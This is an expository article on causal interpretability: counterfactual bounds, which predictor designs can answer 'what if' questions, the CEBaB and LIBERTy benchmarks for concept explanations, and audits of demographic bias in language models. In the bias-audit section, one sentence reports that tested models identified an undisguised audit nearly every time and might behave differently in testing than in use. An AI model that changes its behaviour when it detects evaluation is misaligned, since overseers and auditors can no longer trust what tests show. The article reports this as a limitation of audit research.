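Suppose we asked a random half of a large group to smile and the other half not to. We already know that we would find high cheekbones in 60% of the first half and 30% of the second. Each person would be in only one half, so we still wouldn't know how many people have high cheekbones both when they smile and when they don't.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in general. It distinguishes three layers of causal question: seeing, doing and imagining, which covers counterfactuals. Its causal hierarchy theorem shows that data from one layer almost never determine the answers to all the questions in the layers above. Lee and colleagues explain that many causal models can fit the same observations and still imply very different answers about interventions and counterfactuals.

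With a causal graph that has no hidden common causes, we can calculate the effects of interventions from observational data. In the example, we can calculate that 30% of people would have high cheekbones under do(not smiling). To answer counterfactual questions, we also need to know something about the functions. If we assume that smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones, the third row of the table must be zero. Only model B satisfies this, so the answer is exactly 0.5.

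For smiling, we could also photograph the same people twice, once with a smile and once without, and count how many belong in each row. This works if nothing else that affects their cheekbones changes between photographs. For age, we would have to wait several decades to take the second photograph.

### Which predictors can answer "what if"

Hwang and colleagues ask which predictor designs avoid this problem. They treat the whole chain from concepts to prediction as one model and group these models by whether the predictor's input is the image, all the concepts or only some of them. A group is "causally interpretable" for a question if any two models in it that produce the same joint distribution of concepts, images and predictions also imply the same answer. The term describes a type of design in relation to a question, not how easily a person can understand the predictor.

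The first result is that predictors that take the image as input are never causally interpretable, for any graph and any choice of concepts to change. To see why, suppose that a man's good mood makes him smile and also brightens his eyes. One classifier responds to the mouth and another to the eyes. If smiles and bright eyes always occur together, the two classifiers agree on every photograph. But if the man had kept his good mood and not smiled, the first classifier's label would have changed and the second's would not have.

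Reading concepts instead of pixels is not always enough, as the smiling man shows. Let T be the set of concepts that the predictor reads and C the set that we change. Hwang and colleagues prove that the design is causally interpretable for this question exactly when

T ⊆ C ∪ ND(C)

where ND(C) contains the concepts that are not downstream of anything in C. The predictor may therefore read the concepts we change and any concepts that the change can't affect. A predictor that reads smiling and gender passes the test for "what if he had not smiled?". One that also reads cheekbones fails, because cheekbones are downstream of smiling.

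The predictor that reads all three concepts can still answer some questions:

| Concepts changed | Can it answer? |
|---|---|
| Gender | yes |
| Cheekbones | yes |
| Smiling | no |
| Smiling and gender | no |
| Smiling and cheekbones | yes |

The paper's list mistakenly swaps the last two rows, but these answers follow from the theorem. Changing smiling and cheekbones together is easier than changing smiling alone because we choose the new cheekbones rather than infer them. For the same reason, if a predictor's only inputs are concepts, we can always determine direct effects, which hold the other listed concepts fixed, but not always total effects.

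When a design passes the test, we can compute the answer from ordinary data:

P( ŷ under do(C = c') | x ) = Σₜ P( ŷ | t, with C set to c' ) · P( t | x )

We read the concepts t from the image x, replace the changed ones, look up the prediction, and average over any uncertainty about what the image shows. Suppose a predictor that reads smiling and gender labels 70% of smiling women and 50% of smiling men as attractive. If we are 90% sure that an unsmiling person in a photograph is a woman, the probability that the predictor would have labelled the person attractive with a smile is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. This calculation assumes that we estimate P(t | x), the probability of the concepts given the image, correctly. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in reading the concepts carry over into the answer.

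Using the formula when the test fails can give an impossible answer. For the man with high cheekbones, the formula would replace "smiling" with "not smiling" and leave his cheekbones high. The predictor that needs only one of the two features would then keep the label "attractive" with probability 1, although no causal model that fits the data gives a probability above 0.5.

### The cost in accuracy

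A designer usually wants a predictor to use as many concepts as possible while still answering the required questions. Hwang and colleagues show that there is always a single largest set. For each question, we list the concepts that the test allows, and then keep those that appear on every list:

T_max = ∩ᵢ ( Cᵢ ∪ ND(Cᵢ) )

For "what if this person had smiled?", the set can include smiling, gender, age and hair colour, but not cheekbones, because smiling affects them. We only need to know what smiling affects to find this set, so most of the causal graph can remain unknown. Hidden common causes among the concepts don't matter either.

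Adding a concept to the predictor's inputs can only raise its best achievable accuracy and can only reduce the number of questions we can use it to answer. This is the paper's trade-off between accuracy and causal interpretability. How much accuracy we give up to answer a question depends on which other concepts are affected by the one we want to change. For example, if we want to use a predictor to answer "what if she had been old?", its inputs can include a label for age, but not wrinkles, grey hair or reading glasses.

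The researchers tested this on BarMNIST, a set of 60,000 images of coloured handwritten digits, some with a bar across the top. Each image has three binary concepts: whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), its colour, and whether there is a bar. The digit affects the bar, so high digits usually have one and low digits usually don't. Digit and colour are correlated, but neither causes the other. The label to predict is 1 if there is a bar or if digit and colour don't match. A tenth of the labels are then flipped at random.

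They trained four predictors that use different sets of concepts. Because they had written the process that made the images, they could compare each estimated counterfactual with the true one. For three of these sets, the table also gives the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, calculated from the published process.

| Concepts the predictor reads | Best possible accuracy | "What if the digit had been different?" | "What if the colour had been different?" |
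|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, colour, bar | 90% | wrong | right |
| Digit, bar | – | wrong | right |
| Digit, colour | 85% | right | right |
| Digit | 69% | right | right |

The results matched the theory. Every predictor handled changes of colour, because colour affects neither of the other concepts. In training, the predictor with all three concepts was the most accurate and the one with only the digit was the least accurate. Leaving out the bar lowers achievable accuracy by about five percentage points, and leaving out colour as well lowers it by another sixteen, with no benefit for these two questions.

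In a second version, the bar affected the colour, and both affected which digit appeared. The task was to predict the digit, and the goal was to estimate what the predictor would have predicted without the bar. The estimates were close to the truth for a predictor that used only the bar, but far off for one that also used the colour.

The researchers also trained predictors of attractiveness on celebrity photographs and asked what would have happened if each person had smiled. The predictor that used smiling and gender consistently gave higher scores for the smile. When they added cheekbones, or cheekbones and an open mouth, as inputs, the estimates often showed no increase. They point out that the first result agrees with common sense, but nobody knows the true counterfactuals for these faces. Some of the difference is expected, because the formula holds cheekbones and mouth fixed and so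 leaves out any effect a smile has through them.

This advice is for someone building a new predictor. An auditor who has to explain an existing photo classifier can't choose its inputs.

### How a black box can still be explained

The first theorem seems to contradict the framework of Bjøru and colleagues, which computes counterfactual explanations for any classifier, including one that takes only pixels as input. Neither paper discusses the other, but their assumptions suggest that they differ only in what they treat as known at the start, and that their conclusions would agree if they started from the same knowledge.

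In the proof of the first theorem, the probability of a counterfactual prediction breaks down into two factors:

P( ŷ under do(C = c') | x ) = Σ P( ŷ | h is run on x' ) · P( x' under do(C = c') | x )

where the sum runs over every possible image x'. We can compute the first factor by running the explained model h, so the classifier itself isn't the obstacle. The second factor is the probability that photograph x would have become photograph x' if the concepts had been different. The data contain only one photograph of each case, so they can't determine this factor.

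The gap is wide because Hwang and colleagues assume very little about how images arise. The concept-to-input map α can be any function, and the noise that shapes the image can overlap with the noise that determines the concepts. For example, the same mood causes both the smile and the bright eyes.

Bjøru and colleagues assume much more: that we know α, that we can invert it, and that w is independent of z. Under the last assumption, w can't include bright eyes, because that would make it correlated with smiling. We would have to add bright eyes to the concept list.

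Under these assumptions, most of the uncertainty disappears. Only the concepts downstream of C are unknown, and we can draw any combination of them with α and run h on the result. Let D be the concepts downstream of C, and r the unchanged concepts. Then

P( ŷ under do(C = c') | x ) = Σ P( D = d under do(C = c') | z ) · I[ h(α(c', d, r, w)) = ŷ ]

where the sum runs over the possible values d. Everything on the right is known except the first factor, which depends on the noise of the downstream concepts. The independence of w also matters here, because otherwise w might contain information about that noise.

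If the changed concept affects nothing else on the list, the sum has only one term. In the face study's graph for the age classifier, glasses affect no other concept, so one new picture and one run of h give an exact answer to "would she have received a different label with glasses?" Age affects both grey hair and glasses, so the question "would she have received a different label if she had been old?" remains partly open, for the same reason as the question about the smiling man's cheekbones.

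Our assumptions about α and w have therefore made the black box explainable. If a generator learned α from photographs, those assumptions may be false, and the theorem applies again. In the face study, for example, w was the whole photograph, so it wasn't independent of z.

### Answers that come as intervals

When we know the graph but not the functions, we can compute the score under every set of functions that fits the data and report the lowest and highest values. Bjøru and colleagues do this with a partly specified causal model, which leaves the noise distribution unspecified. In the most general form of this model, called canonical, each noise term selects one of all possible functions from a concept's causes to its value.

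For grey hair, these are the 16 ways in which hair could depend on age and gender, each with an unknown probability. There are only five equations for these probabilities, one for the share of grey hair in each of the four combinations of age and gender, and one requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Many distributions solve these equations, so a program searches all of them for the smallest and largest values of the score.

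To get a single number, Bjøru and colleagues kept only five of the sixteen functions, which left five equations with five unknowns. For example, they discarded functions in which someone has grey hair when young but not when old. The data then determine the five probabilities, but the researchers chose which five functions to keep. They call the result a reasonable suggestion and add that no amount of data, even from experiments, can reveal the true functions.

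The table compares their single numbers with the intervals. The last column treats the concepts as if none affected another.

| Question | Chosen functions | All functions that fit | Concepts independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the classifier label one particular young woman old, if she were old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |
| For how many people labelled young would being old change the label? | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
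| For how many young women without makeup, labelled unattractive, would makeup change the label? | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |

The woman in the first row has neither grey hair nor glasses. Her score is at the bottom of its interval because of the assumption that ageing doesn't remove grey hair or glasses. The study doesn't give the rates for glasses, but rates of about 1.7% among comparable young women and 6.7% among comparable old women would produce both ends of the interval. If all the young wearers would still have worn glasses when old, 5.0% of the women would gain glasses through age, and her chance would be 0.050 / 0.983 = 0.051. If none of them would have, her chance would be 0.067 / 0.983 = 0.068. Adding the chance of grey hair gives about 0.121 in the first case and 0.138 in the second.

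The second interval is narrow for a different reason. For most people, an older face alone is enough to change the label, so uncertainty about hair and glasses hardly matters.

In all three rows, the score that treats concepts as independent lies outside the interval. For makeup, it is 0.048 below the lowest possible value. If we accept the graph, we can therefore reject all three scores without deciding which functions are right. This can make an interval more persuasive than a single number, which a critic could dismiss by proposing different functions.

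Collecting more data usually narrows a confidence interval, but it would not narrow these intervals. With ten million more photographs, the range for the smiling man would still be 0 to 0.5. The intervals also assume that the graph and the generator are correct. If the graph has an extra arrow, or the generator draws unconvincing old faces, the true score could fall outside them.

Excluding some functions narrows an interval, even if more than one answer remains possible. For example, we might rule out only reversals of greying. The main limit is computation, because a two-valued concept with k two-valued causes has 2^(2^k) possible functions, which is 256 for three causes and 65,536 for four.

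Lee and colleagues also report bounds for some of their counterfactual Shapley values. In their experiment with coloured digits, they calculated the bounds from data in which they had intervened on the concepts. For the ordinary classifier, the bounds on hue's Shapley value included 0 whenever the digit was a white zero. These bounds are consistent with the correct value of 0, but they don't prove that hue had no effect.

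### When the evidence is rare

The width of an interval depends strongly on how common the observed facts are. Suppose we know a person's hair when young and want to know whether it would have been the same when old. Let p be the share of young people with that hair, and q the share of old people with it. The probability that it would have been the same lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) / p  and  min(p, q) / p

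In the invented population, 10% of young people and 50% of old people have grey hair. For a young person without grey hair, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, so the probability of still not being grey lies between 0.44 and 0.56. The probability of sufficiency for age, given earlier as 0.44, could therefore be as high as 0.56 if ageing sometimes reversed greying.

For a young person who is already grey, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and the interval runs from 0 to 1. Such people make up only a tenth of the young, so the grey-haired half of the old could include all or none of their kind without changing the totals. This happens whenever p is no larger than both q and 1 − q.

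The celebrity photographs are a more extreme case. By the study's figures, 0.1% of young women have grey hair, compared with 7.5% of old women. Without further assumptions, the data allow any probability that a grey-haired young woman would still have been grey when old. The same is true for a grey-haired young man. The earlier conclusion that he would certainly have been grey when old depended on the decision to rule out reversals.

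As Bjøru and colleagues point out, two fully specified models that both fit the data can therefore give opposite explanations of the same prediction, each with certainty. Suppose h labels people old exactly when their hair is grey. For a grey-haired young person, one model could imply that they would still have been labelled old, and the other that they would have been labelled young. Here we can dismiss the second answer because we know that hair rarely regains its colour. For concepts we understand less well, we would have no such reason to prefer either answer.

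This is a problem for auditors, who often investigate unusual cases because classifiers are more likely to get them wrong. But rare evidence doesn't always produce a wide interval for the prediction. If h ignored hair colour, uncertainty about hair would have no effect on the score. So it helps to run h on each possible version of the picture before trying to settle which version is correct. If h gives them all the same label, the choice of functions doesn't change that label.

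### Asking an interventional question instead

If the interval is wide and we have no good reason to exclude any functions, we can ask what would happen under an intervention, without using what the photograph shows about the downstream concepts. This requires only the graph, the probabilities of each concept given its causes, α, and h.

For the young woman with neither grey hair nor glasses, the interventional answer was 0.137. This is how often the classifier would label someone like her old if we made that person old. It lies inside her interval, but near the opposite end from the researchers' 0.121. They warn that the interventional answer isn't always a good approximation.

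For the grey-haired young person in the invented population, the answer to an interventional question is a probability of 0.5 that h would return the label "old". This probability describes how h treats old people, half of whom are grey. Telling this person that they had a 50% chance of keeping the label would be misleading, because grey-haired young people might all keep it or all lose it.

Many audits need only interventional answers, such as the average concept effect. An effect within a group is also interventional if the intervention can't change who belongs to the group. For example, how often h would label women old if they were all old is an interventional question, because changing their age doesn't change their gender in the graph. If we ask only about women whom h currently labels young, the question becomes counterfactual, because the intervention can change that label. Probabilities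 of sufficiency and necessity are counterfactual for the same reason, since they always condition on the current label.

A person who wants to know why h rejected them is asking a counterfactual question, and the average for people like them may be a poor answer. If the interval for that person is 0 to 0.5, the explanation should include both ends and the assumption that would narrow the interval. For the smiling man, the assumption is that a smile never lowers anyone's cheekbones, which a few hundred pairs of photographs could test.

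## Testing explanations against known causal effects

Researchers usually can't check an explanation against the true causal effect, because that effect depends on an input that doesn't exist, such as a photograph nobody took or a letter nobody wrote. They get around this by using data for which the missing input is available, either because they know the process that generated the data or because someone deliberately edited it. Many researchers have built such tests for their own methods, as with the coloured digits of BarMNIST. But a test built for one method may favour that method, and it rarely shows how others would perform. A benchmark evaluates every method on the same cases with the same scoring measure. Two text benchmarks evaluate concept explanations this way, and their results differ on which kind of method is best.

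### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the first large benchmark of this kind for natural text, *CEBaB*. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowd workers to rewrite each one as its author might have written it if one aspect of the meal had been different. The aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or absent from the review. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" is rewritten with a friendly waiter, and its rating rises from four stars to five. The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled the aspects of each text and five gave it a star rating. For 99% of the rewrites, the majority label matched the intended change.

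Running a classifier on both versions of a review shows how the change affects its prediction, without any explanation method. For a classifier built on BERT, changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change to the service raised it by 1.42. The human ratings rose by 1.84 and 0.98, respectively. Service therefore affected the classifier's predictions more than it affected people's ratings, and a correct explanation of the classifier has to give the effect of service as 1.42 stars.

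The classifier returns a probability for each star rating, so an individual effect is a list of five changes. A method's error is the average distance between the real list and the one it predicts:

error = average of Dist( h(x') − h(x), predicted effect )

where x is a review and x' is its rewrite. Abraham and colleagues used three distances. To see how they differ, suppose that a classifier has only two outputs, "bad" and "good", and that the rewrite changes them by −0.4 and +0.4.

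| Predicted effect | Cosine distance (direction only) | L2 distance (direction and size) | Norm difference (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4, +0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| +0.4, −0.4 | 2 | 1.13 | 0 |

### A baseline that was hard to beat

Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with Approx, a baseline that uses simple matching on aspect labels predicted by a classifier. The table gives the errors for the BERT classifier.

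| Method | Direction | Direction and size | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approx (matching on predicted labels) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner (regression of predictions on aspect labels) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| INLP (erasure of the aspect from the representation) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Plain difference in averages | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
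| ConceptSHAP (Shapley values for concept directions) | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

No method beat the baseline on all three distances. TCAV was no better than a random guess at predicting the direction of an effect, and ConceptSHAP was worse.

The comparison puts some methods at a disadvantage. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM don't receive the new value of the aspect, so they can't distinguish a change to good service from a change to bad service. CausaLM and INLP only remove an aspect, which is one of several changes in the test. The poor scores of these methods show that they don't estimate how a prediction would change if the service had been good, but they may still help find out whether a classifier uses service at all.

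Gat and colleagues later tested language-model edits on the same reviews, with five explained models. These are the errors averaged over the models and the three distances:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Edits by a small model trained on the human rewrites | 0.28 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 |
| Matching with their causally trained encoder | 0.52 |
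| Approx | 0.58 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 |
| A random review with the new aspect value | 0.66 |

Edits performed much better than the other methods. The encoder trained on star ratings did no better than a random choice, perhaps because it places reviews with the same rating close together. The nearest review with good service would then tend to have the same rating as the original, so service would seem to have no effect.

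### A causal model that ends in a language model

A human rewrite is only a guess at what the diner would have written. The reviews are also short, and the workers changed one aspect while holding the rest constant, so the benchmark can't test whether a method accounts for the effects of one concept on another. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human writer with a fully specified process. Each of its three datasets has a structural causal model with published equations that set the concept values, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text of about 300 words.

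| Dataset | Text | Causal structure | Outcome | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | Gender, age and race affect the nurse's job, and all of these affect the risk of violence | None, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease | Post on a medical forum | The disease causes seven symptoms, and two of these also affect headache | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
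| CV screening | Personal statement | Gender, race and age affect education, which affects experience, certificates and volunteering | Three grades of candidate | 998 |

GPT-4o also receives a persona (a few invented facts about the text's author) and a template (an outline for the text). For the forum posts, the templates came from real Reddit posts. The persona and template serve as the residual factors w. To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues keep them and all the noise fixed, change one concept, recompute everything downstream, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They set its temperature to zero so that it always chooses the most probable next word and chance doesn't add further differences.

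In the CV data, for example, education is

education = 0.4 · (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). Women have the code 0 for gender and men 1. For a white woman (race 2) in the middle age group (age 1) with noise of 0.2, the result is 1.4, which rounds to a bachelor's degree. As a man, she would have had 1.8, which rounds to a master's. Another equation makes certificates more likely with education:

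certificate = 0.15 · (education + experience) + noise

With an experience code of 1 and noise of 0.1, this rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so he also gains a certificate. The new statement describes a man with a master's degree and a certificate who tells the same anecdotes. An edit that changed only the words for gender would miss the degree and the certificate.

Toker and colleagues drew on published studies and statistics for the graphs, but they invented the equations. Treating race as a number from 0 to 3 has no basis in reality, and they don't claim that the equations describe real nurses or applicants.

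### Getting the order right

LIBERTy has two scores. Error distance is the average of the three distances from CEBaB, so 0 is perfect. The second score, order-faithfulness, turns a requirement that Gat and colleagues had proposed into a number. If one change has a larger true effect than another, the explanation should rank it higher. For true effects e₁ and e₂ and estimates m₁ and m₂, the score is

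the share of comparisons in which sign(e₁ − e₂) = sign(m₁ − m₂)

taken over all pairs of concept changes and all output classes. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Suppose that a higher degree raises the probability of the top grade by 0.30 and a certificate raises it by 0.10.

| | Higher degree | Certificate | Average error | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.30 | 0.10 | | |
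| First method | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 | right |
| Second method | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.11 | wrong |

The second method's estimates are closer to the true effects for both concepts, but it still ranks the concepts in the wrong order. An auditor deciding which concept to investigate first would do better with the first method, while an auditor reporting the size of an effect would do better with the second. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves more generally that three ways of measuring faithfulness can rank explanations differently, so choosing one is not a neutral decision.

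### Matching overtakes editing

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o only instructions. The table shows averages over models and datasets for the seven methods that explain single predictions.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
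| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to predict the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, ranks concepts only for a whole dataset. Its order-faithfulness was about 0.4 on that task, compared with 0.84 for fine-tuned matching.

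Erasure has a separate row because it was tested only on the disease data and the three trained models. On those cases, edits scored 0.59 and 0.47 and fine-tuned matching scored 0.29 and 0.79, so erasure ordered effects about as well as editing and much worse than matching.

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one on CEBaB, where edits did best and an encoder trained on the outcome did no better than choosing matches at random. The difference probably isn't due to Toker and colleagues averaging three matches instead of using one. When Gat and colleagues averaged ten, the encoder trained on star ratings still scored 0.53, against 0.54 for random matches.

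Part of fine-tuned matching's lead also comes from the choice of explained models. Its encoder is a DeBERTa trained to predict the outcome, which makes it almost a copy of one of the models it has to explain. For that model it scored 0.16 and 0.88. For GPT-4o it scored 0.48 and 0.70, barely ahead of matching on concept probabilities, which scored 0.52 and 0.68. For Llama 3.1 it had almost no lead. In explaining GPT-4o's grading of CVs, edits had the lowest error distance, 0.43 against 0.50.

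Even the better methods can miss an effect that an auditor is looking for. In CV screening, race had the third-largest effect on GPT-4o's predictions, after work experience and education, but neither fine-tuned matching nor language-model edits ranked it in the top three.

### Why edits lost their lead

Toker and colleagues argue that a method can score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors. A person asked to change how a review describes the service alters a few words and leaves the rest, and a language model does much the same. Consistent with this, the best editor in Gat and colleagues' test was the small model trained on human rewrites. In LIBERTy, by contrast, the correct answer follows from equations that the editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was not given, so it could not infer that in this dataset men get more education and education leads to certificates.

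This is plausible, but two of the benchmark's results fit it badly. If failing to follow the causal model were the main problem, edits should do best on the disease data, where changes spread least. Five of the seven symptoms there affect no other symptom, so a correct edit to one of them only has to change that symptom. Yet edits did worst on this data, with scores of 0.67 and 0.36, compared with 0.47 and 0.58 on workplace violence.

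Telling the editor about the causal graph didn't help much either. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CV data and the three trained models. They write that the best prompt named the concepts to hold fixed and the concepts that might change as a result, but it comes third in their table, at 0.57 and 0.54. The best scores, 0.54 and 0.58, belong to a prompt that listed every concept and let the editor decide what else to adjust. Fine-tuned matching reached 0.28 and 0.79 on the same cases.

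Another possible cause is that the reference effects include more than the concept. GPT-4o rewrites the whole text for each counterfactual. In one published example, removing slight weakness from a patient's symptoms also changed the sentences about her job and her birdwatching. If such changes shift the prediction, they are included in the reference effect of weakness but not in the estimate from an editor that alters only a few words. The order-faithfulness of edits for Llama 3.1 on the disease posts was 0.10, far below chance. Ties could produce a score that low, because the difference between two equal estimates is zero and never has the right sign. Ties would be common if small edits often left the prediction unchanged.

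We could distinguish between the two explanations by giving the editor the concept values recomputed from the causal model. If its estimates were still poor, the wording would be the cause.

### Does the result hold outside GPT-4o's writing?

The reference effects in LIBERTy are correct only for texts that GPT-4o wrote from these equations. Toker and colleagues reply that the benchmark doesn't need realistic causes, because an explanation has to be faithful to the explained model, not to the world. But someone choosing a method for real letters needs to know whether the best method on LIBERTy would also be the best on those letters, and the reversal between the two benchmarks is a reason to doubt that it would.

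Their human checks help only a little. Thirteen annotators rated how plausible each pair was as an original and its counterfactual, with an average of 4.4 out of 5, but a text that seems plausible to a reader can still affect a classifier differently from a human text. The annotators also found only 85% of the intended concept values in the CV statements, compared with 98% in the interviews and 100% in the disease posts. When GPT-4o leaves a person's race out of the statement, changing race in the causal model can't have its full effect on the prediction.

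Part of matching's advantage should carry over to real data, though. In LIBERTy, the candidates for a match come from the same writer as the text to be explained, while the edits come from a model that did not write it. Similarly, with job applications, the candidates are letters by other applicants, while the edits come from a model that is not an applicant. But the only evidence here from human-written text is CEBaB, where edits won by a wide margin, although the correct answers there also came from human editors. To settle the matter, a benchmark would need people to write both versions of each text from concept values supplied by a causal model.

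### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs also show how strongly each model responds to a concept, independently of any explanation method. For each case, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the three class probabilities, which total at most 2, and then average over cases. The last row gives the effect on the outcome in the causal model.

| Model | Violence: race | Violence: gender | Violence: age | CV: race | CV: gender | CV: age |
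|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| True effect | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

Among the trained models, Qwen came closest to the true effects on the violence data, but all three underestimated the effect of age in CV screening. Good accuracy on a dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned how large each cause's effect is, though these models' accuracy was only 49% to 74%.

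Toker and colleagues conclude that Llama and GPT-4o respond less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The results only partly support this. In the violence data, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race than any other model did. Llama's scores on the same data are between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including non-demographic ones such as department and seniority, so it seems insensitive to all of them. Because the measure adds up absolute changes, a score that is the same for every concept may come mostly from rewording.

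These are also total effects. In the CV data, gender affects the outcome only through education and what follows from it. A model that never used gender itself would still get a positive score, because the man's statement describes a better education.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and are well behind current models. Later studies cover newer models, but they measure the models' responses directly and don't test explanation methods. Most of these studies change a name or a label and hold everything else fixed, so they estimate direct effects.

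In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender.

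Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in LIBERTy, had the largest gap in favour of Black names. It gave different answers to the two résumés in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out. We can't attribute all the changed decisions to race, because the two names in a pair also differ in other ways, and swapping one white name for another might also change some decisions.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, addressed this problem by using several names per group and measuring how often a model changed its answer when given the same prompt again. They gave 17 models medical cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons across the models was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the differences in rated pain were all within one point on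 a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less certain, and the first study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

In contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers to medical questions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers would change if the same prompt were run twice. Young and Matthews cite measurements in which such repeat runs changed 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical decisions, depending on the model. Variants of one medical model changed more than 60% of their answers, which random variation is less likely to explain.

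A null result also needs evidence that the test could have detected an effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) planted disparities of known size and confirmed that their measurements tracked those sizes. They then found no reliable effect of applicants' names in hiring, lending or medical triage. The effect of candidate order was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also identified an undisguised audit nearly every time, so they may behave differently in the test than in use.

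### A protocol for one's own problem

Anyone who wants to rely on an attribution method can test it first on the model and kind of data they care about.

1. Write down the effect to estimate: which concept, from which value to which, total or direct, and for one case or on average. A name swap can't check an estimate of a total effect.
2. Collect pairs with a known answer. A simulated process with a plausible causal graph can supply many, and a smaller set of real pairs, such as the same people photographed with and without glasses, guards against its artefacts. If individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.3, then 100 pairs give their average with a standard error of 0.03. Don't let the method train on these pairs.
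3. Measure the noise. Run the model twice on the same input, then reword the input without changing any concept, and swap names within a group. An effect no larger than these changes isn't evidence about the concept.
4. Plant an effect. Train one copy of the model to rely on a concept by a known amount and another to ignore it. The method's estimates should follow the planted amount and fall to about zero for the second copy.
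5. Include cheap competitors: an answer of zero for every concept, the plain difference in averages, and matching on predicted labels. If most true effects are small, answering zero can achieve a low error.
6. Choose the score by its use, with order-faithfulness for deciding what to investigate and error for reporting sizes. Give the results for each concept separately, because a good average can hide a failure on race. Correct for the number of comparisons.
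7. Repeat the test whenever the model or its settings change. The error distance of fine-tuned matching was three times as large for GPT-4o as for DeBERTa. In Young and Matthews' study, the share of responses that gave the same reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings.
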